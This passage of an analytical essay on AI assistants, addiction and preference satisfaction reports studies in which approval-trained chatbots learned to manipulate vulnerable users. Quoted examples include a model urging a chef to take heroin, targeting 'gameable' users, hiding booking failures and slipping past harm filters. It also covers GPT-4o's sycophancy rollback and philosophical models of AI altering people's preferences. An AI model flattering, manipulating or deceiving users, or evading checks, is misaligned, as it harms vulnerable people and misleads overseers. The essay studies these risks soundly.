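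Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The conference version of the paper (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation with a chef who, after an overdose, promised his wife he would stay off heroin. A food critic is coming that evening, and the chef, who thinks the drug used to help him create his best dishes, asks whether a small dose would be all right just this once. The trained model agreed that heroin brings out his creative genius and called taking it "a great idea". In another conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards is thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for more. The model described this as borrowing against her future winnings and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

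The setup partly explains this result, because at this stage every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement. The speed of the change was more surprising, because this training method can only reinforce answers that the model happens to produce, and a safety-trained model rarely produces anything like praise for heroin. Williams and colleagues suspect that the method is good at finding small differences between acceptable answers and building on whichever ones please users slightly more.

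### Finding the few users who reward bad advice

In real conversations about addiction, many people would probably rate an honest answer higher. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for endorsing whatever they were tempted to do, while the others rewarded it for encouraging them to change. The model also saw a short note about each user, similar to a chatbot's memory, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

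Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the other 98 per cent properly. Williams and colleagues show this with two nearly identical users, both called Mateo, who keep losing their temper with their kitchen staff and wives and want to stop. They send identical messages, but a note describes one as independent and the other as gullible. The model praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to help him look for its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that his wife needed to be more submissive. That advice could hurt him as well as his wife and staff, who have no say in the rating.

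A note that calls someone gullible almost tells the model that the user is gameable, so the researchers also tried other clues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one test, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the people who liked red, and learned it faster than it had with the word "gullible", perhaps because that word made it more careful at first. In another test, the notes and opening messages gave no clue, so the model had to identify gameable users from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful answers in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with everyone else. These tests don't show that 2 per cent would be enough when the clues are weak. A model that often guesses wrong loses approval each time it encourages someone who wanted honesty, and it has less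 approval to gain from guessing when gameable users are rarer.

Asking the model to reason before it answered almost never stopped it from encouraging harmful habits. In a talk about the experiment, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described a simulated user with a methamphetamine addiction who feared losing his job if he couldn't stay alert. The model wrote in its private reasoning that a therapist had a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful, and that it would leave out the negative consequences. It then told him to take the drug. Williams and colleagues found that such reasoning nearly always appealed to the user's well-being, even in cases they had designed to make that difficult. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer, so the reasoning is weak evidence of anything like an intention to manipulate.

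### Why the remedies worked poorly

As one remedy, the researchers added safety examples to each round of training, taken from public datasets in which people had compared safer and less safe answers. This did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data, but it did make the model look safer on a standard test. The test gave the model 25 attempts at completing each of 400 unfinished sentences. The original model wrote at least one toxic ending for 12 per cent of the sentences. That share rose to 18 per cent after training on approval in the therapy setting, but was only 4 per cent when the safety examples were mixed in.

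The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, before the model could learn from them. In some versions, GPT-4o-mini followed a general instruction or a written set of principles, and in another it scored harm on a five-point scale. In another version, the researchers used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and combining two of them didn't add their benefits together.

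The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy setting, it flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to encourage harm from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying outright about successful bookings, but the model began talking people out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first. This answer hides the failure as well as the lie did, and the user is less likely to find out. Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole because the ratings still reward manipulation after a developer removes one form of it.

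Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them regardless of the facts). Few of the users represented in those tests resemble the ones it had learned to exploit. A developer can look for harm in the training conversations, but outside testers usually can't see those conversations.

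The experiment shows that each step in this process can occur, but not how often it does in practice. The researchers chose which simulated users would reward bad advice and made the booking tool fail every time. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how common it is. Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024, but similar behaviour also emerged in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from the same period, which found that training on human ratings could teach a model to persuade people that its wrong answers were right.

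### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

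The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said users' ratings had probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

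OpenAI also relied too heavily on user approval when it decided to release the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add one and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users react well.

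The episode is evidence for part of the chain. OpenAI added users' ratings to its training, and the resulting model pleased people in ways that OpenAI considered harmful. But OpenAI changed several other things at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the flattery the ratings caused. It also didn't report the model singling out vulnerable users, which was the most worrying result of the experiment with simulated users.

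### What real users reward

Whether training on approval is dangerous depends largely on whether people approve of conversations that are bad for them. In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at how people rate conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They searched for conversations that could lead a person to believe something false, replace their own value judgements with the assistant's, or let it decide matters that ought to reflect what they care about. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a conversation alone rarely shows whether the person ended up worse off.

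Severe cases were rare. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, the most common severe kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

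The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for all three risks. But ratings were well below average when people had let Claude decide for them and showed signs in the same conversation that this had gone against their values. Many of these people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. People who had come to hold false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

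These ratings come from the minority of users who choose to give them, and each rating covers a whole conversation. A language model did the classifying, although its classifications were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale more than 95 per cent of the time. The study also can't show how the same people would have rated a more challenging answer. Even so, one would expect this pattern if people reward what pleases them at the time and object only once they notice the harm.

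Developers can train with a reward model that has broader criteria than raw user ratings, and this may produce different behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The rate of disempowering replies changed little as the number of answers to choose from increased. This is more reassuring than the result with Llama, and it involves a far more capable model. But the test only selected among finished answers and didn't train the model on those choices, and a reward model that doesn't penalise a harm won't correct it.

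### When a user argues against their own goal

People who want to break a habit often argue for keeping it. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios that test how models respond when a person's long-term goal conflicts with something they strongly want now. In one, the person wants to get fit without injury but is drawn to extreme workouts rather than gradual training.

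In the longest version of the test, an assistant defended the person's goal through ten rounds of pushback. Qwen3 235B, a large open model, played both the assistant and the person. In Kelley and Riedl's statistical model, the odds that the assistant would side with the person's immediate wish rose by about 40 per cent with each round. Giving the assistant a description of the person's age, personality and circumstances made no significant difference by itself, but the assistant gave way significantly more often when the simulated person used those details to argue from personal experience.

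If the gambler says he has thought about it and that betting is the only thing that has helped since his divorce, the assistant may be right to take this new information into account, since people are entitled to change their goals. GoalPref-Bench, however, keeps the goal fixed as what the person genuinely wants, so it counts every concession as a failure. The test also used only one model and no real people, and it can't show whether training on approval caused the model to yield.

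Personal details can also make models less compliant. In another part of the study, Kelley and Riedl asked nine models 250 personal questions from Reddit, with and without a description of the person asking. A judge model rated the personalised answer as more accepting of the person's view of the problem in only 27 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would have meant no difference. The personalised answers were warmer but questioned the person's assumptions more. So a model with more information about someone doesn't necessarily exploit it, and much may depend on what its training rewarded.

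### Heavy use and dependence

The gambler might also become dependent on the chatbot itself. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied such dependence in a four-week trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

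People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial more emotionally dependent on it, after allowing for their initial dependence. They were also lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of compulsive use. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. Few participants were very dependent to begin with, and the average dependence score after a week of use was 1.45.

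But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, so heavy use could be a result of loneliness as well as a cause. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so changes over the four weeks could have had other causes, such as holidays or the season. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

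The random assignment gives firmer evidence about the effects of design, and it shows that a feature that keeps people talking does not always make them dependent. People with the expressive voice spent about six minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with just over four for those using text. But for the same amount of time, voice users were less dependent than text users, though the advantages of voice tended to fade with longer daily use.

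### Whether to train for the long term instead

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, argues that the problem comes from what developers measure. Training on ratings assumes that what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them over time. The paper calls this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". Users get relief, speed and reassurance during the conversation, when they can reward them, but the harms build up over months and can't be attributed to any one answer. The paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on with AI but gradually lost expertise. A doctor could have correctly rated every answer as useful and still have lost skills.

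They don't claim that training is the only cause of such harms, many of which also depend on how people and institutions use the technology. The harder objection is that it is difficult in practice to tell whether a chatbot's answers helped someone in the long run. Suppose the gambler stops betting after talking to a chatbot forty times over three months, but in that time his sister has also taken charge of his bank card and he has changed jobs. The developer will probably never learn that he stopped. If it did, it would still have to work out which of the forty conversations helped, if any. Thumbs-up ratings, by contrast, reach the developer within seconds, and each is attached to a particular conversation.

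Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to aim for long-term well-being but accept that it is hard to train for. Computer scientists call this the credit-assignment problem. When a result comes late and depends on many steps, training tends to follow whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect. A company that earns money from use also has little reason to reward an answer that ends the conversation. Anderson and colleagues propose asking people later about regret, clearer thinking and progress towards their goals, and judging a series of conversations instead of single replies.

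In Sharma and colleagues' data, some people regretted the messages they had sent and gave the conversation a low rating, so asking users to rate it again after a week would probably catch more cases of that kind. A later rating would help less with people who had come to believe something false, because they were still pleased. OpenAI planned after the GPT-4o episode to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which has the same weakness.

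Rewarding later results could also make manipulation worse. A model rewarded for approval of its next answer has an incentive to flatter the gambler. If the reward depends instead on how he feels in three months, the model could earn it by helping him quit, or by gradually persuading him that his losses don't matter. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work predicting that manipulation will be most serious when a system optimises over long periods. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. What a developer measures therefore matters as well as when, because a chatbot can more easily influence whether the gambler says he feels content than whether he has paid his rent.

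Somebody still has to decide which results are good for the gambler, which brings back the risk of paternalism. Anderson and colleagues would therefore make their well-being mode optional. A user could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or act as a coach who challenges them. The coach would have to give reasons for its objections, and the user could always overrule it. This respects the user's choice, but the protection is weakest when the gambler most wants to bet. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were stricter because changes to them took effect only the next day.

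## Working out what an addicted user would want on reflection

On Monday a gambler says he wants to stop, and on Friday night he asks for a betting site. An assistant built to follow his preferences has to decide which preference to act on. It could consider what he would want if he knew the facts, which of his desires he would like to act on, or what kind of life he prefers overall. It could also set his wants aside and consider what is good for him. Each question requires different information, and each gives a bad answer in some cases.

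### What he would want if he knew the facts

Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* quotes a very demanding definition from the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a person's informed preferences are those they would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. To apply this definition to the gambler, an assistant would have to know which facts he lacks and how learning them would change what he wants.

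Explaining the facts to a gambler is easier than working out what he would want once he understood them. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, 18 of them red, an even-money bet of £20 on red loses about 54p on average. Once the assistant has explained this, the gambler might give up roulette, or he might reply that 54p a spin is a fair price for an exciting evening. The assistant can't observe what he would want if he were fully informed, so it has to guess.

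The definition also describes someone unlike the person asking. An ideal gambler, always calm and never reasoning badly, might enjoy one small bet and go home, but the real gambler would keep betting. A better question is what the ideal gambler would want for the real one, given the real one's weaknesses. He might well tell the real gambler to leave his bank card with his sister, even though he wouldn't need that precaution himself.

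People can also knowingly choose to be worse off. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest or get an important boost to your career. You could choose the forest without thinking it would be better for you. If the gambler spent this month's rent on an operation for his sister, he might be worse off, but an assistant should not block the payment for that reason alone. Sobel argues that what matters to people often differs from what makes their own lives go well, and that they may not want others to consider only their well-being.

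The objection Gabriel takes from Hume, that a well-informed person can still want anything at all, is harder to meet. Parfit (1984) gives two cases in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. One man knows that he could make great progress in applied mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. Another would most like to spend his life causing as much pain as he can without getting caught. Neither man lacks any facts, so if the best life for a person is the one he would want when fully informed, these lives are best for them.

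Parfit thinks it is no defence to say that real people who knew the facts would never want such things, because anyone who says this concedes that a fully informed preference could be bad for the person who has it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw the same difficulty and concluded that what is good for someone is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. Sidgwick's test rules out counting grass, but only because somebody has judged that counting grass isn't worth a lifetime. An assistant that applied the test to the gambler would need a similar judgement about betting.

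### Which of his desires he sides with

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed another way to sort a person's desires, based on what the person thinks of them. He used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains how he distinguished persons, who have such volitions, from "wantons", who act on their desires without caring which ones move them.

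Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he sides with the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, his will isn't free in Frankfurt's sense because it isn't the will he wants to have, according to notes from Pomona College. The willing addict has the same craving but is happy to act on it, and he would try to bring it back if it began to fade.

A willing addict and an unwilling one might take the same drug equally often, so an assistant would need evidence beyond a record of their use to tell them apart. A gambler may tell his doctor that he wants to quit just to end the conversation. Leaving his bank card with his sister is better evidence that he is unwilling, because it makes gambling harder. The assistant could then refuse his request for a betting site on grounds that he accepts. If he is a willing addict, his second-order desires give the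 assistant no such grounds.

Second-order desires aren't always wiser than the desires they oppose. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood imagines someone whose severe religious upbringing has left them with an aversion to innocent pleasures. Heathwood thinks it would be best for this person to lose the aversion, and next best to enjoy the pleasures anyway. An assistant that always favored second-order desires would help this person avoid those pleasures out of shame.

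Parfit shows that a rule of ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have leads to an absurd result. Someone in great pain strongly wants to be out of that state and would rather not have that desire, so the rule implies that the pain isn't bad for them. It would also give no weight to an addict's wish for relief from withdrawal. An assistant has to distinguish a desire that the addict resents because of what it makes him do from one that he resents because he is suffering.

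### Adding up desires or judging a whole life

Parfit's own solution starts from an imaginary drug. Someone offers to inject you with it. If you accept, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if you go an hour without satisfying it, and you will always have ample supplies. The injections are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the rest of your day stays the same. Most people would refuse the offer, and would regret the addiction if the person injected them anyway.

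Parfit calls a theory of well-being "summative" if it gives each satisfied desire a positive score and each unsatisfied one a negative score, according to its strength, and then adds up the scores. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 9, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2 and also counts once a day:

Daily change in score = 9 − 2 = +7

Across 40 years, or about 14,600 mornings, the total is about 102,000. On this view, the injection has made you much better off. Giving more weight to your wish not to be an addict wouldn't solve the problem, because the desire for a stronger drug could outweigh it again.

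Parfit would count only global preferences, meaning preferences about your whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict and, once addicted, to stop being one. Your desire for the drug each morning isn't counted separately, because you already took it into account when you formed that preference. To apply this test to the gambler, an assistant would ask him to compare a year with betting to a year without it, instead of asking what he wants tonight.

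Heathwood doubts that Parfit's imaginary drug is possible. If you strongly want the injection, notice it happening and still want it while it happens, it is hard to see how you could fail to enjoy it. And if you do enjoy it, the habit is much like drinking coffee every morning, and we may think something is wrong only because we call it an "addiction". The rat experiments that Bernheim and Rangel cite weaken the point about enjoyment, because they suggest that wanting can grow without liking. The coffee comparison is harder to answer, because Parfit's example leaves out nearly everything that makes real addictions bad.

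Real gambling can do great harm, so the two theories may agree about it. Losing his flat would frustrate many of the gambler's strong desires, and a complete sum would include them all. But a machine is unlikely to have one, because bets are frequent and easy to record, while his wish to keep living near his sister may never appear in the data.

Heathwood also finds the idea of a global preference unclear. You can consider this morning's injection as a whole part of your life, so it is unclear why your wish for it doesn't count as a global preference. Preferences about whole lives can also conflict. Parfit would rather have fifty excellent years than an endless life that is barely worth living. Heathwood asks us to compare the fifty years with a hundred that are about 95 per cent as good, then the hundred with two hundred that are slightly less good, and so on. The longer life seems better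 at every step, but enough steps lead to the drab life that Parfit rejected.

A series of small choices can trap the gambler in a similar way. One more evening of betting may never seem enough to turn a good year into a bad one, but he might reject a whole year of such evenings. The assistant would get different answers depending on whether it asked him about each evening or about the year.

### When an AI can create the wants it satisfies

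If satisfied desires are all that count, an AI can succeed by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy. Zinke points out that one can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Changing the preference is sometimes kind. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents might try to interest her in painting. But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and installs strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. This would maximize satisfaction, but most people would not want to be connected to the machine.

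Second-order desires don't prevent this, since Zinke notes that the machine can change those first. Global preferences don't prevent it either. They protect the person in Parfit's example only because he continues to regret his addiction, and another drug could remove that regret. Heathwood describes a pill of this kind, which would make you content with a new city, friends and career that don't appeal to you now. He accepts that you would be better off taking it, but he wouldn't take it himself and doesn't think refusing is irrational.

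Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. In an assistance game, θ represents a fixed goal. Here it represents a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. The model gives the probability of what comes next as

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

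where s and θ are the present states of the world and of the person's mind, a is the AI's action, and s′ and θ′ are the states that follow. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same bet can score well by the gambler's standards on Friday night and badly by his standards on Monday. Often no plan is best by all the standards he might come to have, and then somebody has to choose which of them the AI should use.

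In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would now score this at −100, but once converted he would score further conspiracy material at +100 each time. An AI that adds up his scores as they come in breaks even on the second step and is ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a simplified setting in which a person can change only once. If the AI can get a higher average score after the change than it ever could without it, every optimal plan over a long enough period changes the person. Planning over a shorter period isn't a reliable safeguard, because some harmful influence, such as clickbait, raises the score immediately.

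They then compare eight objectives that an AI might have when preferences can change. The gambler's case shows how each could fail:

| Objective | Whose standards count | How it could fail the gambler |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His at each moment | The AI makes him keener on betting so that later bets score higher |
| Final | His at the end | It persuades him over time that his losses don't matter |
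| Initial | His at the start | If he starts out keen on betting, it encourages him even after he changes his mind |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have developed without the AI | If he would have sunk deeper into gambling, it serves that preference |
| Constrained real-time | His at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | It can't help him to stop wanting to bet |
| Myopic | His at the next step only | It offers a bet that pleases him now, whatever happens later |
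| Privileged | Those that the designers consider correct | The designers may choose badly |
| Unambiguous benefit | All those he might come to have | If any of them would rank the result below having no AI, it does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues liken the usual form of RLHF to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. They find that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to do much. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what to do when someone's wishes change. Their model can't directly represent what a person thinks about having his preferences changed, which is what concerns the unwilling addict.

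*Constructive Alignment* proposes that the main aim of alignment research should be to govern how AI changes people's preferences, so that people endorse the changes on reflection and manipulation stays within bounds. This rules out the crudest version of Zinke's machine. But an AI that can influence what people want can also influence what they endorse on reflection, so their endorsement can't be the only safeguard.

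### What is good for him, whatever he wants

An objective standard of well-being doesn't depend on preferences, so an AI can't meet it just by changing what people want. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than about which aims are rational. Most accept that well-being includes things like health, security, shelter and social relationships, and measures built on such lists have found some support across cultures. To apply such a standard, an assistant would need to know whether the gambler has paid his rent and still sees his sister. These facts are easier to find out than what he would want under ideal conditions.

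A list of goods doesn't settle how much each one matters to a particular person. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. Parfit uses the case to argue that Freud's life went better because it went as he preferred. Somebody who cared less about thinking clearly might do better to take the drugs. Autonomy is also on many of the lists, so an assistant that refuses to find the gambler a betting site protects one good but gives up some of another.

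Parfit also considers combining the two approaches, so that a person benefits from something when it is worthwhile and they want it. This avoids imposing things on people that they don't care about. But somebody still has to decide whether betting is worthwhile, and many people who bet a little for fun would say it is.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

All the corrections based on preferences assume that, beneath his mistakes and cravings, the gambler has a settled view of what he wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) dispute this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They use "preference purification" to mean the common practice in behavioural economics of treating people's inconsistent choices as mistakes, then reconstructing what they would have chosen without the mistakes. They argue that this practice models each person as a perfectly rational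 agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Kleinberg and colleagues' system 2, for example, has clear preferences that system 1 merely obstructs.

Infante and colleagues test the idea on a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine a version of Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all available information. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may still be unable to tell which matters more, and in that case he makes no error of reasoning by taking whatever is in front. So perfect reasoning might not reveal a preference that Joe had all along.

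They also describe experiments in which people's choices conflict but nobody can say which choice is the mistake. Students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The workers were calmer about food after lunch, but that doesn't make their choice then the correct one. This is a problem for an assistant that hopes to learn the gambler's true preferences by asking him in a calm moment.

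A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner rational agent. It distinguishes how well a person reasons from whether their attitudes are coherent, and bases purification on coherence. This makes purification less psychologically mysterious, but an assistant can't decide what to do from coherence alone, because the gambler could make his preferences consistent either by giving up betting or by ceasing to care about his flat.

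Infante and colleagues concede that models with two competing systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, or a former user who avoids places that might trigger a relapse. The gambler who hands over his bank card is a similar case. Their criticism applies more strongly to someone who bets occasionally and has never thought much about it, because an assistant that claims to know what this person "really" wants may be inventing a preference. They would accept a professional who has to decide for a client making inconsistent preferences as consistent as possible, without claiming to have discovered the client's true ones.

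If there is no true preference to find, an assistant that overrides a user's request can be accused of paternalism. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", reply that someone has to put either the cake or the fruit at the front of the counter. They want the person who arranges the counter to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". The first point also applies to assistants, since almost any answer to the gambler will steer him a little. The second is weaker, because Joe's judgement changes with how the counter is arranged.

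Infante and colleagues contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the child's good but doesn't claim that the child is mistaken about wanting it. An assistant that won't find the gambler a betting site should likewise tell him that it thinks he will lose his home, not that he doesn't really want to bet. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch draw a related distinction between rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their choices, and exploiting flaws in how they decide. By that standard, explaining the odds to the gambler is acceptable, but exaggerating them to scare him isn't.

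*Constructive Alignment* points out that public health programmes already treat the desires behind smoking and drug use as legitimate targets for intervention. But an adult usually has to agree to treatment, and an assistant can ask for a user's agreement too.

### A limit the gambler sets for himself

Suppose the assistant raises the subject when the gambler has been paid and hasn't just lost a bet. It explains the odds and asks how much he would be happy to spend on betting this month. Because the wording of a question can change the answer, it also asks how much of his pay he wants to be sure of keeping. If the two answers conflict, it shows him both and lets him decide. He settles on £40 a month, with no betting until he has paid the rent.

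The assistant then asks what it should do if he later wants a different limit. He decides that a stricter limit should take effect at once, but a looser one only if he confirms it seven days later. He could have chosen a shorter delay, or no limit at all.

At eleven on Friday night, he has spent the £40 and asks for a betting site. The assistant reminds him of the limit, declines to find a site and offers to start the seven-day wait. If he has lost interest by the following Friday, the limit stays. If he confirms the change, the assistant lifts the limit, even if it expects him to regret this. A mistake in setting the limit could keep him from betting for a week, which is a small loss. If the limit covered money he might need for food or medicine, he would need a faster way to lift it.

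Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. Her earlier request was pointless if the assistant always obeys the latest one, but she can never change her mind if it always obeys the earlier one. To show why always obeying the earlier request would be a mistake, they adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. The gambler's seven-day delay is a compromise, since his decision on Monday overrides what he wants on Friday night but not a wish that lasts a week.

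This arrangement doesn't assume that the gambler's Monday self is his real self, so it largely avoids the objection from Infante and colleagues. It is still somewhat paternalistic, since on Friday night the assistant refuses an adult something he clearly wants. But the limit has authority because he agreed to it knowing how to remove it, and he can still change it.

The assistant must not use the delay to change his mind. An assistant rewarded in training for pleasing him may encourage him to lift the limit, and one rewarded for preserving limits may shame him into keeping it. The developer could reduce both risks by having him confirm his choice on a plain form outside the conversation, with no reward attached to either answer.

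The following table compares the limit with two simpler policies:

| The gambler's situation | Always comply | Always refuse | Follow the limit he set |
|---|---|---|---|
| He enjoys a weekly bet and can afford it | He gets what he wants | He loses a harmless pleasure | He can bet within the limit, or set none |
| He is trying to stop | The assistant helps him fail | It protects him without asking | It protects him as he asked |
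| He has a good reason to change his mind | He can bet at once | He can never bet | He can bet after a week |
| He is about to lose his home and has set no limit | The assistant helps him lose it | It may prevent the loss | It has no limit to enforce |

Gamblers might well use such limits, as most people did when Allcott and colleagues offered them for phone apps. But a limit in one assistant doesn't stop someone from using a different assistant or going to a betting shop. The gambler's arrangement with his sister may work better, because it is harder for him to pay anyone without the card.

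The willing addict won't set a limit. If he can afford to bet, an assistant has little reason to refuse him. If he is about to lose his home, it can explain the risk and offer him a limit, but if he still wants the betting site, it has to comply or refuse for reasons he rejects. The possible losses are a reason to refuse, since he may be homeless next month if the assistant wrongly complies, but would only miss an evening's betting or find a site himself if it wrongly refuses.

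## Preferences that other people suffer or fall behind

A gambler who gets an assistant's help placing a bet he will regret bears most of the loss himself, but a man who gets its help humiliating his ex-partner harms her. How much the harm to her counts depends on whose preferences the assistant is built to satisfy.

### A robot that serves only its owner

The simplest design ignores everybody except the owner. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a household robot called Robbie with this design. Its owner, Harriet, has forgotten that tonight is her twentieth anniversary dinner, and she is due to meet the secretary-general at half past seven. Robbie reassures her that it has arranged for a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane.

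If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie will take this into account and leave planes alone. If she is indifferent to them, Robbie will harm them whenever doing so benefits her. It might steal from strangers' bank accounts. If a passer-by has a heart attack while Robbie is carrying the shopping home, it will walk on so that the ice cream doesn't melt. These harms are side effects of serving Harriet. Laws might prevent some of them, though Russell doubts that rules can contain a loyal machine that is good at finding loopholes.

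If Harriet is sadistic, other people's suffering becomes Robbie's goal. Robbie would look for ways to hurt them and then, Russell adds, report back so that she could enjoy it. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some circumstances, whether or not the person takes pleasure in it. Someone who wants an enemy to suffer because they think the enemy deserves it might not need the report. A machine looking for a harmless substitute might offer a violent game to a person who only wants a thrill, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a particular enemy to suffer.

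Russell puts these differences into a formula for two people, Alice and Bob:

U_A = w_A + C_AB w_B

U_A is Alice's utility, meaning how well things go by her own preferences. The terms w_A and w_B are Alice's and Bob's own well-being, which includes things like warmth, food and safety. C_AB is Alice's caring factor for Bob. If it is positive, she will give up something to help him, and if it is zero, she is selfish. If it is negative, she gains from his losses even when her own well-being stays the same.

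A robot that serves Alice alone maximises U_A, so her caring factor is the only weight it gives to Bob's well-being. Suppose it is considering something that would cost Bob 10 units:

| Alice's caring factor | Change in her utility from Bob's loss | When the robot goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | If her own well-being rises by more than 5 |
| 0 | 0 | If her own well-being rises at all |
| −0.4 | +4 | Even if her own well-being falls, as long as it falls by less than 4 |

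### A robot that serves everybody

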